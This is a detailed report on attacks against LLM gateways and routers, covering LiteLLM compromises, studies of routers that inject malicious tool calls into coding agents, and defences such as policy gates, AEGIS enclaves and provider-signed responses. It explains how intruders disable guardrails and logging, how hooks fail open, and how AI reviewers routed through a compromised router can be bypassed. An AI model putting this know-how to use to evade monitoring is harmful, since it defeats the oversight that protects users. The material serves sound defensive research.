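On 26 August, Microsoft (2026) described the takeover of a LiteLLM gateway that was in real use, not a honeypot. Microsoft thinks the intruder probably combined CVE-2026-42271 with a flaw in Starlette, a web library that LiteLLM depends on. Exploiting CVE-2026-42271 normally requires a valid key, but the Starlette flaw can remove that requirement. Wiz says other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to the same combination.

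The intruder copied the keys and passwords that the running gateway held, including its master key, which gives full control of the gateway. They used the database password to collect model settings and virtual keys. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner, removed other criminals' miners, and added their own login key to the server, which would have let them return even after a LiteLLM upgrade closed the original hole.

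Microsoft reports no tampering with prompts, answers or guardrails. As in the March and October attacks, the known motive was money. But this intruder could run any code on the gateway, and so could have tampered with the traffic if they had wanted to.

In September, CISA added seven more exploited flaws to its catalogue. They included the Starlette flaw and a third LiteLLM flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Forkast reports that the LiteLLM flaw has a severity score of 8.8 and affects versions before 1.84.0. Wiz discovered it and later saw attackers using it against honeypots.

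Attackers could take over some gateways without exploiting a flaw. In February, Wiz scanned 3,074 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that 294 of them, or 9.6%, accepted the default master key printed in LiteLLM's documentation. Of these, 191 required no key at all.

### Flaws in other gateways

Other gateways have had serious flaws too:

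- **Bifrost.** Some builds before version 2.0.0 let an outsider run code on the server if the management login was off, which was the default. JFrog's *JFSA-2026-001684572* (2026), published on 6 September, gives the flaw a severity of 8.1.
- **Portkey.** OSV's *CVE-2026-82270* (2026) describes a flaw in versions up to 1.15.2 that lets an attacker use the gateway to reach an organisation's internal services. It dates from 28 August and scores 8.7. Portkey had fixed a similar flaw in version 1.14.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66405* (2025).
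- **Envoy AI Gateway.** Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44916 · Go · Github.Com/Envoyproxy/Ai-Gateway* (2026) covers a flaw from 19 May that could change messages between agents and their tools. It scores only 6.3, but it could let a message get past a security check. Another flaw, in GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Envoyproxy/Ai-Gateway package*, let one user take over another's session.

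Switching from LiteLLM to another product is therefore not a reliable defence. All the gateway attacks that Sysdig, Microsoft and Wiz describe involved LiteLLM. But it is the most obvious gateway to imitate with a honeypot, and researchers are less likely to see attacks on products they aren't watching.

The older Portkey flaw also shows why a severity score alone is a poor guide. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as 6.9 under one version of the scoring system and 9.8 under another. A company that patches only "critical" flaws might fix it if it used the higher score but not if it used the lower one.

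### Why administrator access matters for oversight

Guardrails, routing and logging are all gateway settings, so whoever administers the gateway can change them. An intruder with an administrator's account can switch off a guardrail without having to break it.

Suppose a bank uses a guardrail to keep account numbers from reaching a model provider, and an intruder turns it off for one team. The team's requests still succeed, and the dashboard shows nothing unusual. If the intruder also turns off the team's logging, the bank may have no record of what the team sent to the provider. Even LiteLLM's optional record of administrators' changes may not help, because an intruder who controls the server can alter records stored there.

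An administrator could also quietly reroute some requests to a weaker model or to a server that the intruder runs. Users might notice worse answers, but they would have little reason to suspect an attack.

Administrator rights in LiteLLM also give control of the server. The Hacker News explains that, by design, administrators can make the gateway start other programs, and the patches don't change this. Obsidian Security has demonstrated that someone who controls a gateway can alter the answers a coding agent acts on.

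Oversight tools can introduce vulnerabilities. CVE-2026-40217 was in a feature that lets administrators write their own guardrails as code. The feature is useful because every organisation has different rules, but it also means the gateway runs code that people can change while it is in service. The April database flaw involved a different trade-off. SC Media reports that LiteLLM's temporary remedy for users who couldn't upgrade at once was to turn off error logs, so they had to give up some visibility to stay safe.

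### Which defences prevent a takeover

Some defences keep intruders out, while others only reveal them or limit the damage.

| Defence | Prevents a takeover? | Reveals one? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast patching | Yes, through known flaws | No | Flaws without a fix, and intruders already inside |
| No access from the public internet | Yes, by most outsiders | No | Attacks from inside the network |
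| Few administrators | Sometimes | No | Flaws that promote ordinary users |
| Provider keys with spending limits | No | Sometimes, through bills | Tampering that costs little |
| Connections only to approved addresses | Sometimes | Yes, if someone reviews blocked attempts | Data sent through approved services |
| Alerts when the gateway starts unexpected programs | No | Yes | Changes to ordinary settings |
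| Settings compared with a copy kept elsewhere | No | Yes | Changes to the code alone |

Patching would have fixed the flaws used in most of the known attacks. Clark told SC Media that patching can't keep up by itself because attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a flaw in 2025 and now take hours. But he compares an average with some of the fastest cases, and Sysdig sells tools for detecting attacks on running software. Still, Zenity recorded attempts to exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure, so a company that patches once a month could be exposed for weeks.

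Customers of a hosted gateway can get fixes sooner. NIST's *CVE-2026-49468* describes a flaw that could give people without a login access to LiteLLM's management functions. LiteLLM updated its own cloud service before publishing the details, and says none of its cloud customers were affected. But those customers have to trust an operator whose servers they can't inspect.

Taking the gateway off the public internet is probably the best single protection, because it works even against undiscovered flaws. Most gateways serve an organisation's own applications and don't need to accept connections from strangers. But an employee or an infected laptop can still reach a private gateway, and Obsidian's combination needed only an ordinary account, which many developers in a large company would have.

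That combination also shows the limits of giving administrator rights to only a few people. Having fewer administrators leaves fewer passwords to steal, but it doesn't help if a flaw can turn any user into an administrator. Microsoft also recommends restricting the gateway itself, by running it under its own limited account and giving it access only to the parts of the database it needs. This wouldn't have kept the intruder out, but it could have reduced what they reached.

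Spending limits work only if the intruder can't change them. Microsoft suggests giving each team a virtual key with a budget, but the gateway enforces that budget, and a thief with the provider's own key can bypass it. A limit set in the provider's account still applies if the gateway is taken over. Clark also advises checking providers' bills for use from unfamiliar addresses.

### Detecting an intruder

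A gateway normally forwards requests and should rarely need to open a command shell. Microsoft and Wiz both recommend watching for gateways that open one, because this can expose an intruder whichever flaw they used. In Microsoft's case, the opening of a shell was the earliest strong sign of the attack. Looking for suspicious files is less reliable. In one attack on Wiz's honeypots, the miner ran in memory after the attacker had deleted its files, and the gateway reported that a routine connection test had succeeded.

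An intruder who logs in as an administrator and turns off a guardrail wouldn't trigger that alert. To catch this, the organisation can keep its approved settings in a separate repository, require a second person to review changes to them, and have another machine regularly compare the live settings with the approved ones. The comparison has to cover the file from which LiteLLM loads some settings, as well as the administration console. The console never shows that file, and The Hacker News warns that an intruder could hide changes there.

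The other machine should read the settings file and the database directly, since a compromised gateway could return false answers about its own configuration. Even then, an intruder could change a setting and restore it between two checks, or alter the gateway's code without changing any settings. The Hacker News therefore recommends checking the installed code too. The hashes from earlier defences would work well for this, although they can't detect changes that exist only in memory.

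GitGuardian advised victims of the October release to rebuild the system before replacing its keys. That advice applies here too, because code left by an intruder can steal the new keys. In Microsoft's second case, an attack on the document-search platform RAGFlow, the intruder had planted code that copied each new provider key as somebody entered it and could survive a restart.

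## A test of 428 routers sold or given away to developers

The operator of a hosted router has access to its users' traffic from the start, whereas the attackers in the LiteLLM cases had to steal a credential or exploit a flaw to get it. In a study published in April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested 428 routers to see whether operators abuse this access, and found nine that returned malicious commands to a coding agent.

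### How the test worked

The researchers bought access to 28 routers from shops on Shopify and from Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces. They collected another 400 free ones from public online communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes what they did with each router:

1. They opened an account and obtained a key.
2. They connected a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and gave it realistic programming tasks.
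3. They let the agent carry out every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new programs.
4. A separate analysis agent reviewed anything suspicious and classed it as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

The researchers also planted bait in the traffic. It included keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The researchers monitored these keys, and nobody else had any reason to use them. Another key opened a test wallet holding less than $50 in cryptocurrency.

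The researchers counted conservatively. They counted a router as altering tool calls only if it turned one into a command or dependency under an attacker's control, so clumsy reformatting didn't count. They counted a router as misusing an AWS key only if the key later showed activity. This would miss a router that copied keys and saved them for later, so the true number of routers that stole keys may be higher.

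### What the routers did

| Behaviour | Paid routers | Free routers | Share of all 428 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned maliciously altered tool calls | 1 | 8 | 2.1% | 1.1% to 3.9% |
| Hid the alterations from simple checks | 0 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.7% |
| Used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 | 4.0% | 2.5% to 6.3% |
| Emptied the test wallet | 0 | 1 | 0.2% | Under 0.1% to 1.3% |

The two routers that hid their behaviour are among the eight free ones in the first row. The other groups may overlap too, so between 18 and 27 routers did at least one of these things.

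We can't tell from this study whether paying for a router makes it safer. The rate was 3.6% for paid routers (one of 28), with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 17.7%, and 2.0% for free routers, with an interval of 1.0% to 3.9%. No paid router used a planted key, but with a sample of 28 the true rate could be as high as 12%.

Nine is also a minimum, because other routers may misbehave only under conditions that the tests didn't include. A customer who tries out a router for an afternoon could miss such misbehavior for the same reason.

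It also isn't always clear who altered the traffic. Router operators often resell access bought from other operators, and the customer sees only the first router. An honest seller could pass on a command that someone further along the chain had changed.

### How common dishonest routers are

The 2.1% figure describes a particular market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran on one of two open-source templates. Several routers may share an owner or supplier, which would make the intervals above too narrow, because they treat each router as an independent random draw.

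The paper mentions well-known services such as OpenRouter only as background and didn't measure tampering at them. Tampering is probably less common at established services, because they could lose their reputation, contracts and customers, while an anonymous operator who gives away expensive models must cover the cost somehow. The figure is even less applicable to gateways that organisations run themselves, because the operator and the customer are the same. The main risks to those gateways are the malicious packages and intruders described in the earlier cases.

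In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested 20 routers from a more conventional part of the market. These routers had English interfaces and public prices, and accepted credit cards or PayPal. In two rounds, 11 to 18 days apart, the researchers screened 3,332 answers to requests for code and setup instructions and confirmed no malicious additions.

That result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' findings. If 2.1% of all routers altered tool calls, a random sample of 20 would contain no such router about two times in three. Wu and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 0.09% for answers, but the limit for routers would be roughly one in six. They also sent single requests without passwords or a long history, which they acknowledge could miss routers that misbehave only in real agent sessions.

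They did find less dramatic problems:

- **Forbidden tool calls.** Four routers returned tool calls in the first round although the request had turned tools off. Of the 30 calls, 24 came from one router. The official services never did this, and no router did it in the second round. The researchers couldn't tell whether the routers had changed something or the model behind them had ignored the instruction.
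- **Unexplained tokens.** Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. In one example, 36 tokens became more than 4,400. A router that secretly adds its own instructions would produce this pattern, but so would false accounting. At the one router of the five where the researchers could check the account balance, customers paid for the extra tokens.
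- **Different answers.** In the first round, nine of the 20 routers differed from the official service in accuracy on at least one model. Seven were among the ten cheapest. Chance alone would produce a gap between cheap and expensive routers this large about 7% of the time, and a difference in accuracy doesn't prove that a router substituted another model.

Tampering with commands therefore seems to be rare even in the cheapest part of the market, while doubts about whether a router supplies the right model or bills correctly are much more common. Researchers face those doubts as well as hobbyists. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial model services used in 187 research papers. Eleven of the services ran on OneAPI or software derived from it. One of the two templates behind most of the free routers in Liu and colleagues' sample belongs to the same family.

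### Evidence of altered traffic

The study is probably the most direct public evidence that intermediaries alter model traffic in practice. Liu and colleagues observed malicious commands arriving at a working agent in place of ordinary tool calls. The malicious LiteLLM releases stole credentials, but nobody has reported that they changed prompts or answers.

The researchers could not see what the model originally sent, so they judged each command by its content and effects. A model can produce a harmful command by mistake, but it is hard to see why it would choose a command that an attacker controls.

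Stolen keys and altered commands call for different kinds of oversight. An organisation can notice unexpected charges from a stolen key on its bill and revoke the key. If a router alters a command, the provider's records contain a harmless answer, while the agent's own log contains a command that the developer will assume came from the model. Each record looks normal by itself, so somebody would have to compare the two to find the change, and a customer of a cheap router usually can't see the provider's records. Revoking a key also doesn't undo what an altered command did.

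The March attack on LiteLLM relied on a stolen publishing token, and its known harm was theft rather than tampering. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* says the attack shows how tampering can happen in practice, and that the attackers got in through "dependency confusion", a trick that makes an installer fetch a hostile public package instead of a private one with the same name.

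### Routers that the researchers set up as bait

A router with an honest operator can still expose its customers if it relies on a stolen key or a badly secured supplier. Liu and colleagues tested both possibilities.

The researchers first leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups where people share access to models. Others used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4 and to run more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator or somebody else had picked up the key.

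The researchers also set up deliberately insecure routers as decoys on 20 web domains and 20 network addresses. These drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, though some of them were probably routine scanning. Strangers then began using the decoys as links in working chains of routers, which sent other people's traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and the traffic contained 99 passwords, keys or other credentials.

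The people behind those sessions could not have known that their work passed through the decoys. In 401 of the 440 sessions, or 91%, the agent ran commands without asking anyone for approval. A malicious owner in the researchers' position could have changed those commands without fooling a human reviewer. The 91% figure comes from people who use such chains, though, and may be too high for developers in general.

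### Three defences on the developer's side

Liu and colleagues tested three protections that a developer can install without help from the router or the model provider. The figures below, from *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, are based on artificial test data that the researchers generated, so performance in real use could differ.

| Defence | What it caught | False alarms | Main limit |
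|---|---|---|---|
| Strict policy gate | Every altered call in the basic test | 1.0% of harmless commands | An attacker who prepared for it got through every time |
| Anomaly screening | 89% of plain alterations, about half of the disguised ones | 6.7% of harmless calls | Misses many attacks and creates much work for reviewers |
| Append-only log | Nothing in advance | None | Helps only after the event |

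**The policy gate** checks each command just before the agent runs it, and blocks downloads from unapproved sites and installations of unapproved packages. In the basic test it stopped all 1,000 altered calls and wrongly blocked about 10 of 1,000 harmless commands, all downloads from legitimate mirror sites missing from the approved list. But when the researchers simulated an attacker who knew how the gate worked, it stopped none of the attacks. They still rate it the best protection available immediately, as a coarse filter for obvious attacks.

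The gate also has to block commands when it fails. In Claude Code, a developer can build one as a "hook", a small program that runs before each tool call. If the hook crashes or takes too long, Claude Code doesn't block the call, and an agent that needs no human approval runs the command. A typing error in the settings can also disable the hook without warning. Anyone who installs such a gate should test that it blocks a command.

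**Anomaly screening** scores each tool call for suspicious features. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls and the router alters one, the screen would flag about 67 harmless calls at the tested setting and might still miss the altered one. When tuned to flag only 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of plain alterations and almost none of one disguised kind. It is more useful for deciding which calls a person should review first than for blocking calls.

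**The append-only log** keeps each request and response on the developer's side, along with the router's address, details of the connection and a hash of the response. If a router later turns out to be malicious, its customers can find out which sessions and passwords passed through it. Entries are small, at about 1.26 kilobytes each, or 12.6 megabytes for 10,000 exchanges. But the log records what the agent received, which may differ from what the model wrote.

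None of the three defences can prove that a tool call came from the model, which would take something like a signature from the provider. They also do nothing about a router that silently copies secrets, so developers have to keep passwords out of prompts and files that the agent reads, or give the agent keys with very limited permissions. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that detection alone cannot solve the problem, and that a workable defence has to offer some benefit to routers and providers as well as users.

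### What a coding agent does with an altered answer

Liu and colleagues also built a malicious router and connected four agent programs to it. None of the programs checked whether an answer was genuine, and altered tool calls reached them in a valid form at least 99.6% of the time. But a valid tool call might still not run, for instance if a person refuses permission.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) examines how altered answers affect the behaviour of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The researchers recorded an agent working normally on a programming task, then replayed the same model answers through a test router that changed one of them. Models rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so replaying the recording let the researchers attribute any difference in the agent's behaviour to the change.

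The researchers wrote 400 harmful tool calls by hand, 100 for each of four aims: running malicious code, introducing bugs, leaking private data and compromising a project's dependencies. They tried each call on three real bug-fixing tasks, which gave 1,200 runs for each set of conditions.

None of the four agents blocked any harmful calls in any of the ten permission settings tested. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to be read-only, but it relied on an instruction to the model, which can't stop a command that the router inserts after the model has answered. Other settings had an AI model review the agent's actions, but the review requests passed through the same router.

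These results don't cover developers who read and approve every command, because Fu and colleagues excluded Claude Code's default mode to keep human decisions out of the experiment. They also counted blocked calls rather than damaged repositories, and an unblocked call can still fail when it runs. Even so, in the one run they describe in detail, the agent left a routine bug fix to run an unrelated command that downloaded and executed outside code.

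The developer might not notice, because the agents usually finished the task. Their completion rate fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are rough because they come from only three tasks, but they suggest that checking whether the bug is fixed is a poor way to tell whether anything else happened.

Fu and colleagues then added protections to Claude Code. A list of approved sites and packages, similar to Liu and colleagues' policy gate, blocked only 31% to 44% of the harmful calls. The gate had scored 100% because every altered call in its test involved a download or an installation. Fu and colleagues' collection also included 123 calls that created or edited files, and a list of approved sites can't detect whether a code change introduces a bug.

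AI reviewers did somewhat better when Fu and colleagues contacted them directly instead of through the suspect router. They stopped between 39% and 64% of the harmful calls, depending on the reviewer and how well the router had disguised the change. About half of the calls that the most cautious reviewer blocked were harmless, compared with 9% to 14% for the most precise one. One type of tool call, for editing existing files, never reached the reviewers.

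## Running the gateway inside verified hardware

The developer-side defences in the study of 428 routers try to catch tampering after the operator has had a chance to read and alter the traffic. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed removing that chance with AEGIS, a router that handles messages inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated area whose contents even the machine's operator can't read or change. The operator still decides who may connect, which provider account to use and how much to charge.

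Customers don't have to take the operator's word for this, because the hardware can sign a statement of which code the enclave is running, which is called remote attestation. It differs from PyPI's attestations, which describe how a pipeline built a file but don't show what a server runs later.

### From source code to a trusted connection

AEGIS works in seven steps. The first two happen once for each release, the next three at the start of each session, and the last two for every request.

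1. **Publish.** The operator publishes the enclave program's source code, the instructions for building it, and a hash of the result, called the measurement. The operator signs these and enters them in a public log, which makes it hard to give one customer a secret version.
2. **Audit.** The customer reads the source, perhaps with a coding agent's help, and builds it. The build is reproducible, so the result should match the published measurement. The customer's computer stores that value.
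3. **Challenge.** A small program on the customer's computer, called the sidecar, sends the enclave a new random number.
4. **Sign.** The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement of the code it loaded, the random number, and a hash of the certificate for the enclave's end of the encrypted connection.
5. **Compare.** The sidecar checks the signature and all three values. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing. Otherwise it sends the prompt over that connection.
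6. **Route.** The enclave asks the operator's ordinary software which account to use. The reply can name a provider but can't give a network address. The enclave looks up the address in a list that is part of the measured code.
7. **Relay.** The enclave forwards the request and returns the response without changing either. It tells the operator only the token counts, the status and the timing.

The random number stops a dishonest operator from reusing an old statement. The certificate stops the operator from showing a genuine enclave's statement while receiving the prompts somewhere else. The sidecar has to check before it sends a prompt, because the customer can't take the prompt back after discovering that the enclave is fake.

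### The faithful-relay property

Let *b* be the request that the client sends and *b′* the request that the provider receives. Let *r* be the response that the provider returns and *r′* the response that the client accepts. The faithful-relay property is:

Pr[*b′* ≠ *b* or *r′* ≠ *r*] ≤ negl(λ)

In words, a malicious operator has only a negligible chance of getting a changed request to the provider or getting the client to accept a changed response. The symbol λ stands for the strength of the cryptography, roughly the length of its keys. A chance is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or 1 over any other fixed power of λ as λ grows. One chance in 2¹²⁸, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸, gives an idea of the scale.

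To change a message, the operator would have to make the enclave depart from its program, break the encryption between client and enclave, or break the encryption between enclave and provider. Xie and colleagues prove that the total chance is no greater than the sum of these three:

Pr[*b′* ≠ *b* or *r′* ≠ *r*] ≤ Pr[enclave departs from its program] + Pr[client link broken] + Pr[provider link broken]

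The proof assumes that the program copies every byte. The researchers support that assumption with tests and code review, so a customer who doesn't audit the program is relying on someone else's audit.

The operator can still make a request fail, which would interrupt an agent's work but not mislead it. The protection also covers each piece of a response as it arrives, which matters because a coding agent may act on a tool call before the rest comes in. The client can tell if the operator cuts a response short.

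### What the tests show

Xie and colleagues tried the four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues described: rewriting a tool call, swapping a software package for a lookalike, tampering only under chosen conditions, and copying secrets. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. The researchers also recorded traffic on the operator's side during a live response and found only encrypted data. These tests show that the operator's software can no longer read or rewrite messages. They don't measure the strength of the hardware, because the researchers didn't attack it.

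The relay has 851 lines of code. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and a comparable gateway from a company called OpenGradient has 10,434. Less code is easier to audit, but customers also have to trust the enclave's toolkit, base image and build tools. AEGIS shares these with other projects, and the researchers expect the wider community to check them.

To test whether an audit is realistic, the researchers planted ten faults in separate copies of the relay. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. This is encouraging, but with only ten faults, even a perfect score is statistically compatible with missing about three in ten. The researchers also chose faults that broke the relay's stated rules, while someone like Jia Tan would work hard to make a fault look innocent. One of the two faults that Codex missed let the operator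 control which model the request named, even though model substitution is one of the more common suspicions about real routers.

AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, while a model call takes about a second. An ordinary router running the same code adds 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave and its checks account for 2 milliseconds of the delay. The delay grows with the size of the request, to 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. Long agent sessions send large requests, so their delays would be longer than the 5.7-millisecond median. These measurements come from a special build connected to a local test server. With a real provider, the first byte of a streamed answer arrived 5.3 milliseconds later than over a direct connection.

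The main trial with real services sent 100 requests to each of three services, and all 300 succeeded. One of the services, OpenRouter, is itself a hosted router, so the guarantee ends when a request reaches it. OpenRouter can read the request and must be trusted to pass it on honestly.

### What the operator keeps

AEGIS assumes that the provider and its model are honest. If a model produces a dangerous command, the enclave delivers it faithfully.

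The operator also still sees the size and timing of messages, which can reveal a lot about their content. Earlier research reconstructed text from the token lengths in a streamed response. Xie and colleagues point out that a router's operator is better placed to do this than an ordinary eavesdropper, because it handles every connection and can use its own accounts to generate training data. The enclave could hide the sizes by padding messages, but the prototype doesn't.

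Provider keys stay on the operator's side too, which limits how much AEGIS would have helped in the LiteLLM cases. With AEGIS, the intruder Microsoft described in August could not have read prompts in transit or rewritten commands, even after taking over everything outside the enclave. But that intruder took keys and passwords, and the provider keys could still have been stolen. Xie and colleagues suggest encrypting these keys so that only the enclave can use them, but they haven't built this.

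A provider key might let someone bypass the enclave. Trend Micro warned that a thief with a stolen key could read past conversations at some providers. The operator of AEGIS owns the provider accounts, so it might be able to do the same. Customers would need to know whether the provider stores conversations and who can read them.

Attestation also only identifies the code and can't show that it is good. Most changes to billing or account management don't change the measurement, but every change to the relay requires a new audit. A customer can avoid these audits by accepting any new measurement signed with a key it already trusts, but that would bring back the problem from October, when LiteLLM's own pipeline signed a malicious release.

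### Weaknesses in enclaves

Researchers broke several kinds of enclave in 2025 and 2026. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) covers TEE.fail, and *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* (Tom's Hardware) describes Fabricked. *Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News) summarises the other four attacks in the table. SEV-SNP is AMD's system for protecting virtual machines, and TDX is Intel's.

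| Attack | Made public | Hardware | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel, AMD and Nvidia | Physical access and control of the operating system | Protections that users can no longer trust |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host server | The ability to run code inside the protected machine |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Access to protected memory, and forged attestation |
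| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel and AMD | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Interference with protected machines, and forged attestation on TDX |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines | Data from protected machines |
| Mior | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the server's startup software | Access to protected memory, and forged attestation |

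Forged attestation is the most serious result for a gateway, because the sidecar would receive a valid signature and the expected measurement, then send its prompts to different code. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) demonstrated such a forgery on TDX by making their own machine pass as a trusted one. XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports the same kind of forgery on AMD's system using software alone. AMD planned to give server makers the main firmware fix for Mior only in December, so many servers are probably still vulnerable.

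Chipmakers don't promise to prevent all of these attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for not fixing an earlier attack. Schneier objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against people with physical access. His objection is strongest when a router's operator owns the servers, because the operator can open the case and replace the startup software. An operator that rents from a large cloud company usually can't do either.

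AEGIS runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which none of the six attacks targeted. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its Nitro hardware also keeps out AWS staff, and includes this commitment in its service terms. AEGIS customers therefore need to trust Amazon, which is better than trusting an anonymous seller on an online marketplace.

The link between the attestation and the connection can also fail. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. The team found that none stopped an attacker from relaying a genuine server's attestation while the client encrypted its data to a malicious server. The problem affected the system Meta uses for private AI features in WhatsApp.

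It is unclear whether AEGIS has this weakness. Sardar (2026) found no known attacks on systems that perform attestation after setting up the encrypted connection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers designs that include the server's certificate, as AEGIS does, stronger than those that include only a random number. It also proposes proving which organisation holds the machine, since ordinary attestation can't distinguish a server in a guarded data centre from one on an attacker's workbench.

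### Monitoring traffic that the operator can't read

If the operator can't read traffic, it can't monitor the contents either. One example is the bank whose guardrail keeps account numbers from reaching a model provider. If the bank moved its gateway to AEGIS, an intruder could no longer read the numbers there, but the guardrail couldn't detect them either.

| Oversight tool | What the operator can still do | What has to move |
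|---|---|---|
| Budgets and rate limits | Enforce them with token counts from the enclave | Nothing |
| Cutting off access | Revoke a user's gateway key | Nothing |
| Logs | Record who sent a request, when, and to which provider | Records of prompts, responses and tool calls |
| Guardrails | Block a user or a provider | Any check of the contents |
| System instructions | Nothing, because the enclave doesn't change requests | The step that adds them |

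The bank could run its guardrail on each employee's computer, to check requests before the sidecar encrypts them. AEGIS needs a sidecar on every computer anyway, so the bank could install both together. A monitor on the computer could also compare the model's tool calls with the agent's actions. But hostile code on that computer could switch the guardrail off, and the gateway would still receive only encrypted traffic.

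A guardrail inside the enclave would be much harder to switch off. A filter that only blocks requests is compatible with the faithful-relay property, because a blocked request fails. A filter that removes the account number and sends the rest violates the property, because the provider receives a different request from the one the client sent. The filter also adds code to audit, and each new rule changes the measurement. Loading the rules from outside would avoid repeated audits, but whoever supplied the rules could then weaken the filter.

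An enclave could log each exchange by encrypting a copy for the bank's auditors, so that the gateway's administrators couldn't read it. AEGIS doesn't do this, and it would be a substantial addition to a relay that currently stores nothing between requests.

Customers of a cheap hosted router lose little when they lose monitoring, because they had little reason to rely on the operator's monitoring. A company that runs its own gateway loses much more. It may have installed the gateway precisely to read and filter its traffic in one place, so it should have replacement filters and logs working before it switches.

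### Attested gateways already on offer

Several companies sell access to models through enclaves. TrustedRouter, for example, has been in public beta since May 2026 and offers more than 600 models, according to Axios' *AI startup TrustedRouter raises $1.25 million* (2026). It recently processed more than a billion tokens in one day. Its Product Hunt listing, *TrustedRouter*, advertises that the service keeps no logs of prompts or outputs. That is good for privacy, but customers will need their own records to investigate an incident.

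At least one attested gateway now lets customers check the enclave before they send their prompts, although Xie and colleagues criticise existing gateways for allowing this check only afterwards. Phala's *Private AI Gateway* (2026) describes a client that checks the enclave, then encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The gateway also returns a signed receipt showing which route the request took. OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* also describes encrypting prompts to an attested enclave, and adds a separate relay that hides the user's network identity from the enclave.

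These protections work only if the customer uses them. According to Phala's *Verify a Response*, ordinary web clients don't check the gateway's attestation, so developers need a special library or a local proxy. A developer who changes only the address and key, which is all most gateways require, gets an encrypted connection but no evidence of what is at the other end. *teep*, a free program that runs on the developer's computer, can check attestations for several services.

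The prompt may also leave the protected area after it passes through the gateway. RedPill's gateway runs in an enclave and serves more than 250 models, but only some of those models run in enclaves. Phala may send a request to a provider without attestation unless the customer forbids it. NanoGPT's *TEE Verification* warns that even when the model runs in an enclave, gateway layers outside it may contain readable text.

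A commercial service also needs software around the model. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, notes that Venice, another AI service, has to check customers' keys, count their usage and route each request to a provider, which routes it to the machine that runs the model. Bednar argues that attestation should cover all these parts, and ideally the whole path. AEGIS, which is still a research prototype, can leave key checks and usage counts outside the enclave because the software that handles them never receives the prompt.

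## Having the model provider sign its responses

AEGIS needs no cooperation from model providers. If a provider cooperated, an agent could check the instructions it receives without special hardware at the gateway. In May 2026, Luo and colleagues proposed sign-c, a scheme in which the provider signs the parts of each response that an agent will execute. The shim, a small program on the developer's computer, checks the signature before the agent acts.

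Email has a similar system, DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). A message may pass through several servers, any of which could change it. With DKIM, the sender's domain signs the message and publishes the matching public key, so the recipient's server can tell whether anyone has changed the signed parts. The servers in between can still read the message, just as a gateway can still read a signed response.

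### What the provider signs

For each response, a signing program at the provider builds a short record:

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩

Here *s* identifies the session and *t* the turn in the conversation, *q* is the request, and *c* is the part of the response that the agent will execute. The function κ puts each of these into a standard form, and H computes its hash. The provider signs *b* with its private key. The shim then builds its own record from the request it sent and the response it received, and lets the agent act only if the two records match and the signature is valid.

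The standard form of a response contains the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the finish reason, the field showing why the model stopped. It leaves out the explanatory text and the token counts.

Signing the whole response would be simpler, but harmless reformatting by an honest gateway would then cause false rejections. The researchers found that this happened even when they added only the explanatory text to the signed part. Signing less than the full tool call let a compromised gateway change what the agent did.

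Suppose the model sends an agent a tool call to run the tests for a website's login page. The provider signs the call's identifier ("call 7"), name ("run tests") and argument ("login folder").

| What the gateway does | What the shim finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reorders the fields and adds spaces | The standard form gives the same hash | The agent runs the login tests |
| Changes the argument to "billing folder" | The hash differs from the signed one | The shim rejects the response |
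| Sends the same signed call again later | The turn doesn't match | The shim rejects the response |
| Removes the signature | A required signature is missing | The shim rejects the response |
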